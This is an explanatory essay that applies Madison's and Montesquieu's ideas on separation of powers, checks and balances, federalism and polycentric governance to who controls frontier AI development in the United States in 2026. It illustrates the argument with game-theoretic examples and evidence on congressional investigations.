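# Separation of powers, federalism and polycentric governance applied to AI development

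## What it means to divide authority over AI development

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few organisations, called developers, train these models by processing enormous quantities of text and other data on specialised chips until a model performs well. Training produces a file of learned numbers, called weights, which anyone with a copy and enough chips can run. In November 2026, the blog post *AI #195* (Zvi, 2026) listed the newest models as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Google's Hydrogen and Neon. All three developers are American companies, and no government owns any of them.

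Some people think a single body should control AI development. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work as well as people do. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites that call as an example of where Washington's interest might lead. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early 2026 that a government project might be the better way to build AGI, though he thought it unlikely on the current trajectory. In October, Ackerman (2026) argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that oligarchs should not hold what he regards as a weapon of mass destruction. The R Street Institute, a think tank,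 opposed government control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It wrote that every major technological revolution eventually brings a demand that government manage or own the new technology.

The US government has not set up a centralised project, an arrangement in which only one project in a country or alliance trains frontier models from scratch. Its Genesis Mission of November 2025 has the Department of Energy combine supercomputers and datasets into a platform for scientific research, as Asianet Newsable reported in *Trump's New 'Genesis Mission' May Hand AI Stocks A Much-Needed Boost*. The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced in October 2026, coordinates the federal government's dealings with AI companies and reports directly to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord,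 Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. It will not work as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

A government could centralise AI development without seizing any companies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that if a government monopolised the necessary chips, that might amount to a ban on frontier training anywhere else. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) judges that a national project may be the most secure way to build advanced AI, since it can impose strict personnel, physical and cybersecurity standards. But it also calls such a project a significant concentration of power, which its holders could misuse to undermine democracy. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, explains why a single project would concentrate power.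 With no competitors, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice. A single project would also be closer to the government than any one of several would be, because there is only one President. Forethought leans against centralising because of this concentration of power, including the risk of a coup, but calls the overall comparison very uncertain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question what the leadership of a national project should look like.

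### Seven powers over a model

Control of AI development consists of seven powers: deciding to train a model, paying for it, owning the chips, holding the weights, releasing the model, inspecting it and directing its military use. One body could hold them all, but in the United States in late 2026 they are divided among several bodies, which dispute some of the boundaries.

Developers decide what to train. Executive Order 14110 required companies that trained large models to share their safety-test results with the government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes it as the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier development, but President Trump has since revoked it. Investors provide most of the money, though *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) counts equity stakes, subsidies and procurement among the ways governments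 already acquire a claim on the industry. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake. Such a stake may carry no vote, which would give the government a share of the proceeds but no say in decisions. A developer may also train its best model on chips owned by a rival. Elon Musk, whose own company develops frontier models, sells computing power to other developers at a steep markup, according to the Hindustan Times opinion column *AI wars*.

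Holding a model's weights and deciding whether to release the model are separate powers. A developer that sells access over the internet releases the model but keeps the weights, so it can withdraw the service at any time. Publishing the weights, as several Chinese developers do, gives up both powers permanently because nobody can recall the copies. In 2026, Anthropic used its power over release to hold back its model Mythos, which gave others time to repair security flaws that the model had exposed.

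The boundary is least settled in military use. SoylentNews, relaying a report by Fortune, wrote in March 2026 that the Defense Department had threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which lets the president designate critical goods for which businesses must accept government contracts. At about the same time, a software developer asked Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, whether its contracts would compel it to give the department access to an AGI. She said no: "We control which models we deploy." She may well be right about the contracts, but the Defense Production Act exists for cases in which the government can override a company's refusal.

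Inspection is weaker. In a White House accord of September 2026, technology companies agreed to work with "independent auditors", the Hindustan Times reported. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that the accord leaves each company's board in charge of its audits and assigns no government body to read the results or punish a breach. If he is right, the power to inspect lies for now with the people it should restrain. James Madison stated the principle behind this objection, that "No man is allowed to be a judge in his own cause," in *The Federalist Papers, No. 10*, one of the newspaper essays of 1787 and 1788 that defended the proposed American constitution.

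### Tyranny and faction

Madison names two dangers that people tend to confuse. One is tyranny, which *Federalist, no. 47* defines as "the accumulation of all powers legislative, executive and judiciary in the same hands". The definition applies whether one person, a few or many hold the powers, and whether they inherited them, appointed themselves or were elected. An elected president who held all three powers would therefore be a tyrant, even with good intentions.

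Each of the three powers has a rough counterpart in AI development. Writing the rules for frontier models is a legislative act, building and using a model is an executive act when a government does it, and judging whether the builder broke the rules is a judicial act. A national project that did all three for its own models would have the structure Madison feared, at least within its field. A private developer that writes its own safety policy, trains the model and grades its own tests has a similar structure, but it cannot tax or arrest anyone, and Madison reserved the word "tyranny" for the concentration of government powers.

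Madison defined a faction as a number of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, "united and actuated by some common impulse of passion, or of interest" that runs against the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community. A faction may have no power. It becomes dangerous through capture, when it gains control of an institution and uses the institution's powers for its own ends. Madison worried less about minority factions because a majority can defeat them "by regular vote". This safeguard works only if a faction needs votes, and a few people in charge of a very capable model might need fewer of them.

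### Telling the arrangements apart

Separation of powers assigns different functions of authority to different institutions, run by different people. For example, Congress could let the Department of Energy train a frontier model and leave the decision to release it to a commission. But if the energy secretary chose and paid the commission's members, the functions would be separated only formally. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison argued that the members of each branch of government should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should depend on the others as little as possible for their pay.

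Checks and balances are powers that let one institution block, review or punish what another does. The Bolch Judicial Institute's *Tension by Design* (2025) explains that separation sets the bounds of each branch's power, and checks lie where those bounds overlap. Congress would have a check on the Energy Department's model if it could refuse the next year's funding. Madison argued in *Federalist No. 48* that separation could not last unless the departments were "connected and blended" enough to give each some control over the others. He had noted in No. 47 that the British king could not make a law by himself but could veto any law.

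Federalism divides authority between a central government and regional governments, each with powers the other cannot abolish on its own. For example, a state might require AI developers to report accidents while the federal government controls chip exports. Congress might override the state law (lawyers call this pre-emption), but it could not abolish the legislature that passed it. Madison saw a "double security" in this arrangement because the people divide their power between two governments, and each government then divides its share among departments.

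Polycentric governance has many formally independent decision centres with overlapping responsibilities, which take account of each other under some shared rules. For example, a national safety institute, an insurer and a private auditor might all test the same model, report in a common format and follow an agreed procedure for handling conflicting results. Without the common format and procedure, governance would be fragmented, with just as many centres but no means of acting together. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that AI law is already fragmented, because data protection, product safety, competition and national security rules each start from a different picture of what AI is and share no account of who is responsible for what. It proposes a federal and polycentric design instead. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports polycentric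 governance with an argument from James Scott, a critic of state planning, that central schemes fail when they suppress local practical knowledge.

*The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) simulates AI agents that can keep control for themselves or delegate it to a centre, and calls a period polycentric when at least two constituencies of workable size coexist. The simulation has built-in rules for joining and leaving. Outside a simulation, somebody has to supply such rules and get the centres to keep them, which is harder than counting the centres.

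Ordinary market competition doesn't give AI developers authority over one another. Customers can switch developers, as when a bank moves its programming work from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's.

### Why two rivals are not a separation of powers

Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic can resemble a constitutional arrangement, but it does not divide authority between them, because neither firm may block the other. Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition," which he thought required both "constitutional means, and personal motives". The two firms want each other's customers and have the skill to find faults in each other's models, so they have the motives, but they lack the constitutional means. When Anthropic held back Mythos, its decision bound nobody else. When OpenAI releases a model, Anthropic can criticise it, undercut its price or sue if OpenAI has broken a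 law, but the release goes ahead in the meantime.

Nor do they have different functions. Each decides on its own training runs, holds its own weights and releases its own models, so that there are two nearly complete bundles of power side by side, where a separation would put the parts of one bundle in different hands. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues tabulate the checks that people, states, enterprises and AI systems can apply to one another. Against enterprises they list regulation, antitrust enforcement, strikes and litigation, among others, but they have no entry for what one enterprise can do to another. (Their list of what enterprises can do to the state includes lobbying and regulatory capture, which stretches the word "check" a long way past Madison's use of it.)

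Renting out chips comes closer to providing a veto. An owner who refuses a rival's next contract can slow the rival's training, at least until the rival finds another supplier. Only an owner of nearly all the chips would have a true veto, and no one else in the market could block that owner's own training.

Even so, a rival may well restrain a developer more reliably than a committee would. Forethought points out that a single project's internal checks would be policies that its leaders could reverse, whereas developers in a market must compete to survive. But the same pressure to survive can push both firms into a result that neither wants.

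### A two-player example

A collective-action failure occurs when each party acts on its own incentives and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose developers A and B have each finished a model that needs six more months of safety testing. Each can either do the testing or release immediately. The numbers below are invented scores of the result for each developer, where higher is better.

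| | B tests | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A releases at once** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by releasing. A therefore does better by releasing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both tested. Neither firm can fix this on its own, because switching to testing while the other releases would lower its payoff from 1 to 0.

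The result depends on how the payoffs rank. If releasing early against a rival that tests earned 2 instead of 4, a firm confident that its rival would test would also test, so trust would be enough for both to do so. Forethought allows that competition can reward safer systems, to the extent that customers want them and can tell the difference. An outside authority can also change the payoffs. If it fined every early release 2 points in the original game, releasing early would earn 2 against a rival that tests and minus 1 against a rival that releases early, so testing would be the better choice in both cases.

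A mutual veto would work too. If each firm needed the other's consent to release an untested model, B would refuse A, because A's early release would take B from 3 to 0, and A would refuse B for the same reason. But if the veto covered every release, B could also block a sound model that A had tested for six months and that hospitals were waiting for. B could do this simply to keep a competitor off the market, or it could trade its consent for a concession that makes the model worse.

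Dividing authority can stop a wrong act by one holder of power, but it can also stop or spoil a right act that needs them all. Congress can restrain a president by refusing to pass a budget, but that refusal can also shut down the government, as the Bolch Judicial Institute notes. Madison similarly worried that an executive with an absolute veto over the legislature might not use it firmly enough on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. A commission with the power to stop the Energy Department's model could fail to stop a dangerous one out of timidity, or block one that the country needed to defend itself against someone else's model.

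## How separated institutions restrain each other

In 1748, the French jurist Montesquieu set out which institutions should be able to stop which others. *The Classic Concept*, a chapter on the American separation of powers, records that Madison called him "the oracle" on the subject. Madison then asked what would make an institution use its power to stop another, a question Montesquieu had only partly answered.

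Montesquieu argues in *The Spirit of the Laws* that anyone with power tends to abuse it and to push it as far as it will go. His remedy is that "power should be a check to power". In the chapter *Of the Constitution of England*, he defines political liberty as the peace of mind of people who believe themselves safe, and he wants a government under which nobody need fear anybody else. If legislators also carry out the laws, they can pass tyrannical ones for their own use. If judges make the laws, nothing limits what they may decide. If judges command the executive's force, they can behave as oppressors.

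### Resolving and rejecting

Montesquieu distinguishes two ways of taking part in a decision. The power of resolving is the right to give an order on one's own authority or to amend somebody else's. The power of rejecting is the right to annul what somebody else has resolved. He gives the king only the power of rejecting over legislation. If the king lacked it, the legislature could vote itself any authority it wanted and would soon strip him of his. But if he could also write laws, he would be a legislator, and liberty would be lost.

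A commission that could only refuse the release of a frontier model would have the power of rejecting. If it could also order changes to the model, it would begin to exercise the power of resolving. Regulators may well start ordering changes, because a refusal with a list of conditions is often more useful to a developer than a plain refusal. But the commission would then help design the model it is supposed to judge.

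Montesquieu denies the legislature a matching veto over the executive. He thinks executive action has natural limits and consists mostly of "momentary operations", so interrupting it does more harm than good. He blames "infinite mischiefs" in ancient Rome on the tribunes' power to halt the executive as well as legislation. His legislature may instead examine afterwards how the executive carried out the laws, and punish ministers who advised a breach, but never the king.

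Montesquieu's case against a veto depends on executive acts having natural limits. That assumption suits a troop movement or an embassy better than the publication of a model's weights. The official who published the weights could be punished after an inquiry a month later, but nobody could recall the copies. Montesquieu's case is therefore weak for irreversible acts, and a veto beforehand seems the better control for them, even if it slows decisions.

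He also wants the legislature to grant money and command of the armed forces for a year at a time. If it granted either permanently, the executive would no longer depend on the legislature. The US Constitution follows a similar principle when it forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at once. This control works badly for computing hardware. Congress could refuse to fund a government data centre's electricity and salaries for the next year, but the government would still have the chips already paid for and any model already trained on them.

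Formally separate institutions can also fail to restrain each other much when their members come from the same group. Montesquieu's example is Venice, where one council legislated, another body governed and a third judged, but all three drew their members from the nobility, which made them "almost one and the same power". He allows that the separation moderated the nobles somewhat, because they did not always agree and their tribunals tempered one another. A modern equivalent would be a developer, its auditor and its regulator who all recruited from the same few laboratories, or branches of government whose members put party loyalty first.

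Montesquieu's chapter on England is an argument about constitutional design, not a report on how England worked. He writes that the laws established political liberty and that it was not his business to examine whether the English enjoyed it. The American states provided evidence on whether such designs work in practice, because they put separated powers into their constitutions and then, in several cases, ignored them.

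### Why written limits failed

Madison argues in *The Federalist 48* (1788) that marking the boundaries of each department precisely in a constitution is not enough. Most of the American states had relied on such "parchment barriers", and he cites Virginia and Pennsylvania as evidence that they failed.

Virginia's constitution declared that nobody should exercise the powers of more than one department at a time. Madison cites Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, who found that the legislature had ended up with all the powers of government anyway. Jefferson wrote that "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one." He explained that judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their pay, and some for their jobs, so they were unlikely to object if it took over their work. If they did object, the legislature could make its decision a statute, which bound them.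 As a result, it had decided disputes that belonged in court, and it was getting used to directing the executive throughout its sessions.

Pennsylvania had a council of censors, whose duty was to check whether the other institutions had kept to the constitution. It met in 1783 and 1784 and found flagrant violations by the legislature. The legislature had passed many laws without first printing the bills for public consideration, as the constitution required. It had also violated trial by jury, taken over executive powers, decided cases that belonged to the judges, and changed the judges' salaries, which the constitution expressly fixed.

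Madison's evidence comes from only two states, which he chose while arguing for a new constitution, and he concedes that the war accounted for some of the breaches. Jefferson was also complaining about a legislature that had given him orders. But the evidence supports Madison's limited conclusion that a boundary on paper is "not a sufficient guard". One clear violation of a clear rule would be enough to show this, and the censors found several. They found them after the event, however, which suggests that inspection alone may not prevent breaches.

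Pennsylvania's executive had also broken the constitution, which Madison attributed partly to its size. The state had a large executive council, where others had a single governor or a small group. He argued that the council's members risked unauthorised measures more freely because they did not feel individually responsible for its actions and drew confidence from each other's example. Adding people to a board or committee is therefore a poor substitute for giving another body the power to refuse.

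Madison thought the legislature was the branch to fear. Its powers were wide and hard to define, so it could disguise an encroachment as an ordinary law, and it alone had "access to the pockets of the people". The executive's powers were simpler, so any usurpation by it would be obvious. The University of Louisville's *On the Separation of Powers and Checks and Balances* remarks that Madison's view may surprise a modern reader, since the presidency has grown so much. His reasoning has held up better than his conclusion, and it implies that the body to fear is whichever has the least definite powers and the most control over other people's income. In frontier AI, that could be a department that is both a developer's largest customer and the judge of whether the developer threatens national security.

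### Independence, means and motive

Madison wanted each department to have "a will of its own" so that it could defend its own boundaries. Ideally, he wrote, the people would choose the members of every department through channels that had no communication with one another. He made an exception for judges for two reasons. Judges need unusual qualifications, so they should be chosen by the method most likely to find qualified people. They also have permanent tenure, which would soon destroy any sense that they depended on whoever had appointed them.

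An inspector of frontier models also needs unusual qualifications, and so few people have them that a popular election would be a poor way to choose one. By Madison's reasoning, a president could safely appoint the inspector if the post were permanent. But an inspector on a five-year term, unlike a judge appointed for life, may want to please the developers under inspection in the hope of working for one afterwards. The term would have to be very long, or the law would have to bar inspectors from taking those jobs.

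Montesquieu distrusted permanent judges. He wanted a court of ordinary people, drawn at certain times of the year and sitting only as long as necessary, so that citizens would "fear the office, but not the magistrate". Permanent tenure and rotation both make judges hard to control. A developer has little time to win over the members of a rotating panel, but they also have little time to learn about the models they are judging. Permanent judges seem better for frontier models, because the tests change from one generation to the next.

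Independence makes it possible for officials to resist another institution, but they also need a motive. Madison supplied one by tying "the interest of the man" to the rights of the office. A senator who lets the president spend money without a vote loses some of the influence that made the seat worth winning, and so may defend the Senate's powers even without caring about liberty. Madison expected this mechanism to work in both private and public affairs, wherever people arrange offices so that each can check another.

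Because the departments will still be unequal, Madison would weaken the strongest by dividing it, as the Constitution divides Congress into two houses elected in different ways. He would also give the executive, the weaker department, an ally through a "qualified connection" with the weaker house of the legislature. This would lead that house to defend the executive's rights without abandoning its own branch. A weak AI inspectorate could gain an ally in the same way. If a Senate committee received the inspectorate's findings directly and relied on them for hearings, it would have a reason to protect the inspectorate's budget and access.

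*The Classic Concept* lists the links between branches that the American Constitution finally made. The president can veto a bill, and two-thirds of each house can override the veto. The president appoints judges with the Senate's consent, and they serve during good behaviour. The House and Senate together can impeach and remove a president. The chapter also distinguishes between using such links to stop one branch from encroaching on another and using them to supervise generally how a branch does its own work. A court might prevent the Defense Department from seizing a model without authority but have no role in judging whether the department uses its own models wisely.

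Huq (2016), in *The Negotiated Structural Constitution*, argues that Madison's account overstates the conflict between institutions. The branches of government constantly bargain over their powers, as do the states and the federal government, and Huq thinks this is unavoidable. An institution can use its veto to protect itself or trade it for something else it wants. Some of these trades are harmless or useful. Economists have modeled how the public's gain from a veto depends on what its holder wants in exchange for giving it up.

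### Two officials and one fund

Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997), in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, argue that checks and balances work by setting the executive's interests against the legislature's while requiring both to agree on policy. In their companion paper, *Separation of powers and accountability* (1997), they warn that a badly designed separation can leave voters worse off than before if it creates a "common pool" that both bodies draw on. In this approach, politicians want public money for themselves, and voters can only reward or dismiss them. The following example uses invented numbers to show why the two designs have such different results.

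Suppose one official controls a fund of 100 each year and can steal any part of it. At the end of each year, voters see how much is missing and dismiss the official if it exceeds a limit, r. The official values next year's money at 80 per cent of this year's. Stealing everything brings 100 now and nothing later. Stealing r every year is worth r + 0.8r + 0.64r and so on, which adds up to 5r. The official will respect the limit only if 5r is at least 100. Voters must therefore tolerate a loss of 20 a year, because under a stricter limit the official would do better by stealing the whole fund and being dismissed.

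Now suppose two officials can each draw on the same fund without the other's permission. Voters see only the total loss, so they keep both or dismiss both. If the limit allows each to take s, an official who respects it gets 5s over time, while one who cheats gets everything the other has not taken, or 100 − s. Restraint therefore requires 5s to be at least 100 − s, so the lowest workable s is about 16.7, for a total loss of about 33.3. An official who cheats gives up only one share of the tolerated theft but can still grab most of the fund. Worse, an official who expects the other to empty the fund expects to lose office anyway, and so has every reason to grab first.

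More generally, if the fund is F and officials value next year's money at a fraction d of this year's, voters can limit their loss to (1 − d)F with one official and to 2(1 − d)F/(2 − d) with two. The loss is larger with two officials whenever d lies between 0 and 1, so dividing power in this way makes the abuse worse.

In the last design, the executive decides how much money the two officials may take between them, and the legislature decides who gets it, so neither can take anything alone. The executive knows that the legislature would award itself the whole amount. By approving a theft, the executive would gain nothing and lose an office that carries a salary. If voters tolerate no loss, the executive approves none, and the loss falls to 0. This works even if the executive is no more honest than the legislature, as long as it wants to keep its job.

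| Arrangement | Smallest yearly loss that voters can secure |
|---|---|
| One official | 20 |
| Two officials, each free to draw on the fund | 33.3 |
| Two officials with opposed interests, who must agree | 0 |
| The same two, if they can make a binding secret deal | about 20 |

The final row shows what a bargain of Huq's kind can do when the public is not a party to it. If the legislature can bind itself to hand over half the proceeds, the pair behave like one official and the loss returns to about 20. An earlier version of the companion paper, *Separation of Powers and Accountability* (1996), therefore argues that parliamentary systems need rules for appointing governments that prevent collusion. The zero result also depends on public services continuing, and the officials getting nothing, when the two disagree. If disagreement closed the hospitals, the legislature could demand a payment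 for keeping them open, which is one reason deadlock matters.

Persson and colleagues find that separation of powers also helps voters learn what officials know and would otherwise keep to themselves, and that voters do best by aligning the weaker body's interests with their own. An inspectorate that gained funding and reputation by exposing a dangerous model would have a motive to tell the public what the developer preferred to hide.

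An organisation chart may not show whether two agencies can each run an AI model alone or must act together. Suppose the Defense Department and an intelligence agency each hold a copy of a government model and may run it without asking the other. This is a common pool, and the second holder adds a second opportunity for misuse. If one agency held the weights in encrypted form and the other held the key, neither could run the model alone. Even then, they would restrain each other only if their interests were opposed, because two agencies that both wanted to spy on the same journalists would agree to run the model.

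This argument assumes that voters can detect abuse and that officials fear dismissal, and both assumptions may not hold for AI. Stolen money usually leaves a gap in the accounts, but secret use of a model might leave a log that only the user can read. In the one-official example, the official shows restraint only to keep the future income that comes with office. If taking the whole fund also let the official cancel the next election, the official would lose nothing by taking it, and no limit that voters could tolerate would prevent it. A very capable model might give an official that kind of power, so another institution's ability to refuse in advance matters more for AI than for ordinary graft.

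### Whose consent a developer needs

By this standard, the United States in late 2026 has few real vetoes over frontier AI. Some of the bodies that might hold one are much more independent than others.

| Body | Who chooses its members | Position | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Voters, in separate elections | Fixed terms | Laws and federal money |
| Federal courts | The president, with the Senate's consent | Tenure during good behaviour | Unlawful acts, once somebody sues |
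| Super Intelligence Force | The president | Reports to the president and his chief of staff | Nothing that the president wants |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Companies, whose boards remain in charge of the audits | Dependent on the company | Their own approval |

A developer needs money and chips to begin a training run, and investors or suppliers may refuse to provide them for commercial reasons. The developer does not need a federal licence. Even Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked, gave the government information about training runs but no power to reject them. States can impose their own duties on developers unless Congress pre-empts them.

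The developer also decides whether to release a model to the public. In Montesquieu's terms, the auditors under the White House accord can examine a model but cannot reject it, so they have a motive to restrain the developer but little means of doing so. If its contract allowed, an auditor could resign or publish a damning opinion, and a company that feared its customers' reaction might then hold the model back.

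Congress could license private verifiers and forbid developers to release a model without a verifier's approval. It would then have to decide who pays the verifiers. If developers could choose and pay their own, strict verifiers would lose business. Assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common levy would stop them depending on developers for work. Courts could protect developers from verifiers who refused approval out of malice or timidity, but the public would also need a right to appeal against approvals. If only developers could appeal, verifiers would have a reason to approve too readily, since only their refusals could be challenged.

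Military use of a model requires consent from more parties. Congress must provide the money, the president commands the forces, and the developer must agree to supply the model. The developer's consent matters only while the law allows it to refuse, as the threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic showed. A refusal also covers only the developer's own model. If Anthropic declines a use and a competitor accepts it, Anthropic takes no part but the use goes ahead. So a private firm acting alone can check the executive only when it has something the executive cannot get elsewhere.

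A company that resists can ask a court to decide whether the government has acted lawfully. Federal judges have the independence that Madison wanted, and they have no stake in either side's next contract. But they cannot begin a case themselves, and a developer that depends on federal business may prefer a quiet settlement to a lawsuit. Judges are also limited by the laws they apply. If a statute gives an official wide discretion, a judge has little in the text to hold the official to. Montesquieu called the judiciary "next to nothing" among the three powers because he thought that judges merely pronounced the words of the law. American courts do more than that, but they still face this limit.

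This limit matters most when the executive punishes a developer, for example by barring it from government contracts. Montesquieu's reasoning supports critics of sanctions imposed without published standards. He wanted judgments to follow the letter of the law because people subject to a judge's private opinion would not know their obligations. An official who decides what counts as a threat, decides that a company is one and then imposes the penalty exercises the powers of all three branches. The developer cannot comply in advance with an unwritten rule, and its competitors may learn to avoid displeasing the official even when no law requires it.

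The case for discretion is that rules written last year may not describe what a model can do this year. A detailed standard would also show a careless developer how to barely comply, and the evidence against a company may be secret. Montesquieu likewise argued that one person should hold executive power because it needs "dispatch", or speed.

He also described a compromise. A legislature that believed a conspiracy or a foreign enemy endangered the state could authorise the executive to imprison suspects without the usual safeguards, but only "for a short and limited time". Congress could treat AI emergencies the same way. It might let the executive suspend a developer's contracts or a model's release on its own judgment for, say, 14 days, after which the suspension would lapse unless the government stated its grounds and persuaded a judge. The executive could still act quickly against a dangerous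 model, but it could not keep a company under threat indefinitely without giving its reasons.

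## When separate institutions act as one

If the government needs a judge's approval to suspend a developer for more than 14 days, that rule protects the developer only if the judge might refuse. If one faction has elected the president, won both houses of Congress and filled most of the courts, a developer that the president has punished can appeal to the House, the Senate and the judges and get the same answer from each. The three safeguards then give it little protection. Montesquieu described this problem in Venice, where the same nobility filled every council. In the United States, it usually arises when one political party controls the separate institutions.

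### Parties instead of powers

Two law professors, Daryl Levinson of Harvard and Richard Pildes of New York University, made this case in "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", which the *Harvard Law Review* published in 2006. They accept that politicians are ambitious but deny that ambition makes them loyal to their institutions. Their argument has five steps:

1. Congress restrains a president only if its members want to use its powers. Madison agreed, which is why he tied the interest of the official to the rights of the office.
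2. Members want to win elections and enact policies, and voters seldom reward a senator for protecting the powers of the Senate.
3. Voters judge members largely by party. A member of the president's party therefore tends to gain when the president succeeds and to lose when an investigation embarrasses him.
4. If one party holds both branches, ambition gives the majority in Congress a reason to help the president. If different parties hold them, ambition gives the majority a reason to resist.
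5. How well Congress checks the president therefore depends less on the existence of two branches than on which parties hold them.

A single party had controlled the government more often than not since 1832, according to *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, NYU Law's account of Levinson and Pildes's article. If they are right, Congress was a weak check in most of those years.

Levinson and Pildes do not expect the courts to fill the gap, because judges generally uphold a president's action when Congress has authorised it or silently accepted it. In 2004, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress's 2001 authorisation of military force justified military detentions. If a friendly Congress passed a vaguely worded emergency law on AI and the president then seized a model's weights, a judge might well find that the law allowed it. Levinson and Pildes would give the minority party in Congress some of the tools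 of an opposition majority, such as the power to subpoena witnesses. A minority with that power could question an AI auditor in public, though it still couldn't block anything.

The third step is the weakest. Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at Chicago, admired the article but thought it might overstate its thesis in places. He pointed to Arlen Specter, a Republican committee chairman who had tried, without notable success, to protect Congress's powers under a Republican president. Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, objects that scholars who focus on fights between parties underestimate the constitutional importance of fights within them. A president whose party had split over AI could face real opposition from its members.

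### Madison's large republic

In *Federalist No. 10*, published in 1787 before the national parties existed, Madison argues that a majority faction can oppress others only if its members share a motive and can act on it together. A large republic makes both less likely. It contains more interests, so a majority is less likely to share an unjust aim. A "rage for paper money" might take over one state but would have trouble spreading to the whole Union. Even if a majority shared such an aim, its members would struggle to discover how many they were and to coordinate.

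He adds that people with dishonourable purposes distrust one another, and that the distrust grows with the number whose agreement they need. In a hypothetical plot where each recruit has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, the secret would hold about 60 per cent of the time if the plot needed 10 people, but less than 1 per cent if it needed 100.

National parties weaken this argument because they overcome the obstacles Madison expected distance to create. A party gathers many interests under one label, shows its supporters how numerous they are and organises their votes. But the size of the country still makes it hard for one party to keep control of every institution for long. In the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats took Senate seats from Republicans in states as different as Maine, Kansas and Texas, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026).

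Frontier AI lacks even this protection because it resembles the small society Madison warned about, in which a majority can "more easily" plan and carry out oppression. A few developers employ most of the specialists and buy from a few suppliers. Licensing 50 auditors would add little protection if they all hired from the same laboratories. Capable models could also reduce the number of people a plot requires. At the same 5 per cent risk per recruit, a five-person plot would stay secret 77 per cent of the time.

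### What investigations show

A committee majority can open an investigation without the president's signature, so investigations are a fairly direct sign of whether Congress wants to restrain him. The political scientists Doug Kriner and Eric Schickler identified every congressional investigation of the executive branch from 1898 to 2014, which together took up nearly 12,000 days of hearings, or about 100 a year. They report in Good Authority that Congress consistently investigated more when the other party held the White House.

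The difference was greatest when the parties were far apart, as they were before 1937 and have increasingly been since 1981. In those periods, members of the president's party routinely ignored calls for serious investigations. From the late 1930s through the 1970s, when conservative Democrats often sided with Republicans, Congress investigated presidents of both parties. J. William Fulbright, a Democrat, used his Senate committee to examine Lyndon Johnson's military interventions in Vietnam and the Dominican Republic. This history fits Elinson's objection, but it is less reassuring today because the parties are polarised again.

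Other datasets give a more mixed picture. LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond* (2014) describes work by Parker and Dull, who measured the number of investigations from 1947 to 2004, their length in days and the pages they produced. Under divided government, the House investigated more often and for longer, but the Senate did not. *Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse* (2013), which covers House committees in the same years, finds that "distributive" committees, those that hand out benefits to members' districts, investigated less. A committee whose members all want data centres in their districts might therefore oversee AI poorly, whichever party runs it.

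These are correlations, and periods of divided government may differ in other ways. *Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection* offers evidence closer to causal by using the Seventeenth Amendment of 1913, which let voters elect senators directly but did not change House elections. After the amendment, the Senate became much more likely to investigate under divided government, while the House changed little. Because the amendment changed how senators were elected but not the Senate's powers, the result supports Levinson and Pildes's claim that the motive to investigate comes from elections. The result is hard to reconcile with Parker and Dull's finding of no effect in the Senate after 1947, unless the effect later faded.

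David Mayhew, another political scientist, found no link between divided government and high-publicity investigations from 1946 to 1990. Most of those years fall in Kriner and Schickler's less polarised period, which may explain the disagreement. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) find that Congress also does some oversight under unified government, when committees look at policies that agencies made under an earlier president of the other party. More investigations need not mean better ones. A paper from Brookings (2016), based on the 100 most significant investigations of executive failures between 1945 and 2012, concludes that divided government neither prevents nor guarantees good investigations.

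The Democratic-controlled House of 2019 and 2020, during President Trump's first term, shows how an opposition majority spends its time. In *Divided Government, Disruptive President*, Reynolds and Gode (2021) recorded every House committee hearing and public letter, then used keywords and witness lists to identify which ones involved oversight of the executive branch.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
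| Oversight hearings | 261 | 144 |
| Oversight letters | 541 | 780 |
| Oversight hearings on technology and transportation | 22 | 7 |
| Oversight letters on technology and transportation | 26 | 22 |

The pandemic caused much of the fall in hearings, and committees wrote more letters instead. Without matching figures for a unified government, we can't tell from these numbers how much party control mattered. Technology was a minor concern. Together with transportation, it accounted for about 7 per cent of the oversight hearings and under 4 per cent of the letters. An opposition majority has a motive to investigate whatever hurts the president, which may not include AI.

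Levinson and Pildes's argument will be tested again in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. The president and the formal powers of Congress will stay the same, so if they are right, investigations should rise sharply. NPR reports that Democrats plan inquiries into subjects including the independence of federal agencies and the president's business interests. A rise in AI hearings alone would be weak evidence, because AI is also becoming more important. It would be stronger evidence if new committee chairs investigated decisions from 2025 and 2026 that the old chairs had left alone, such as the threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

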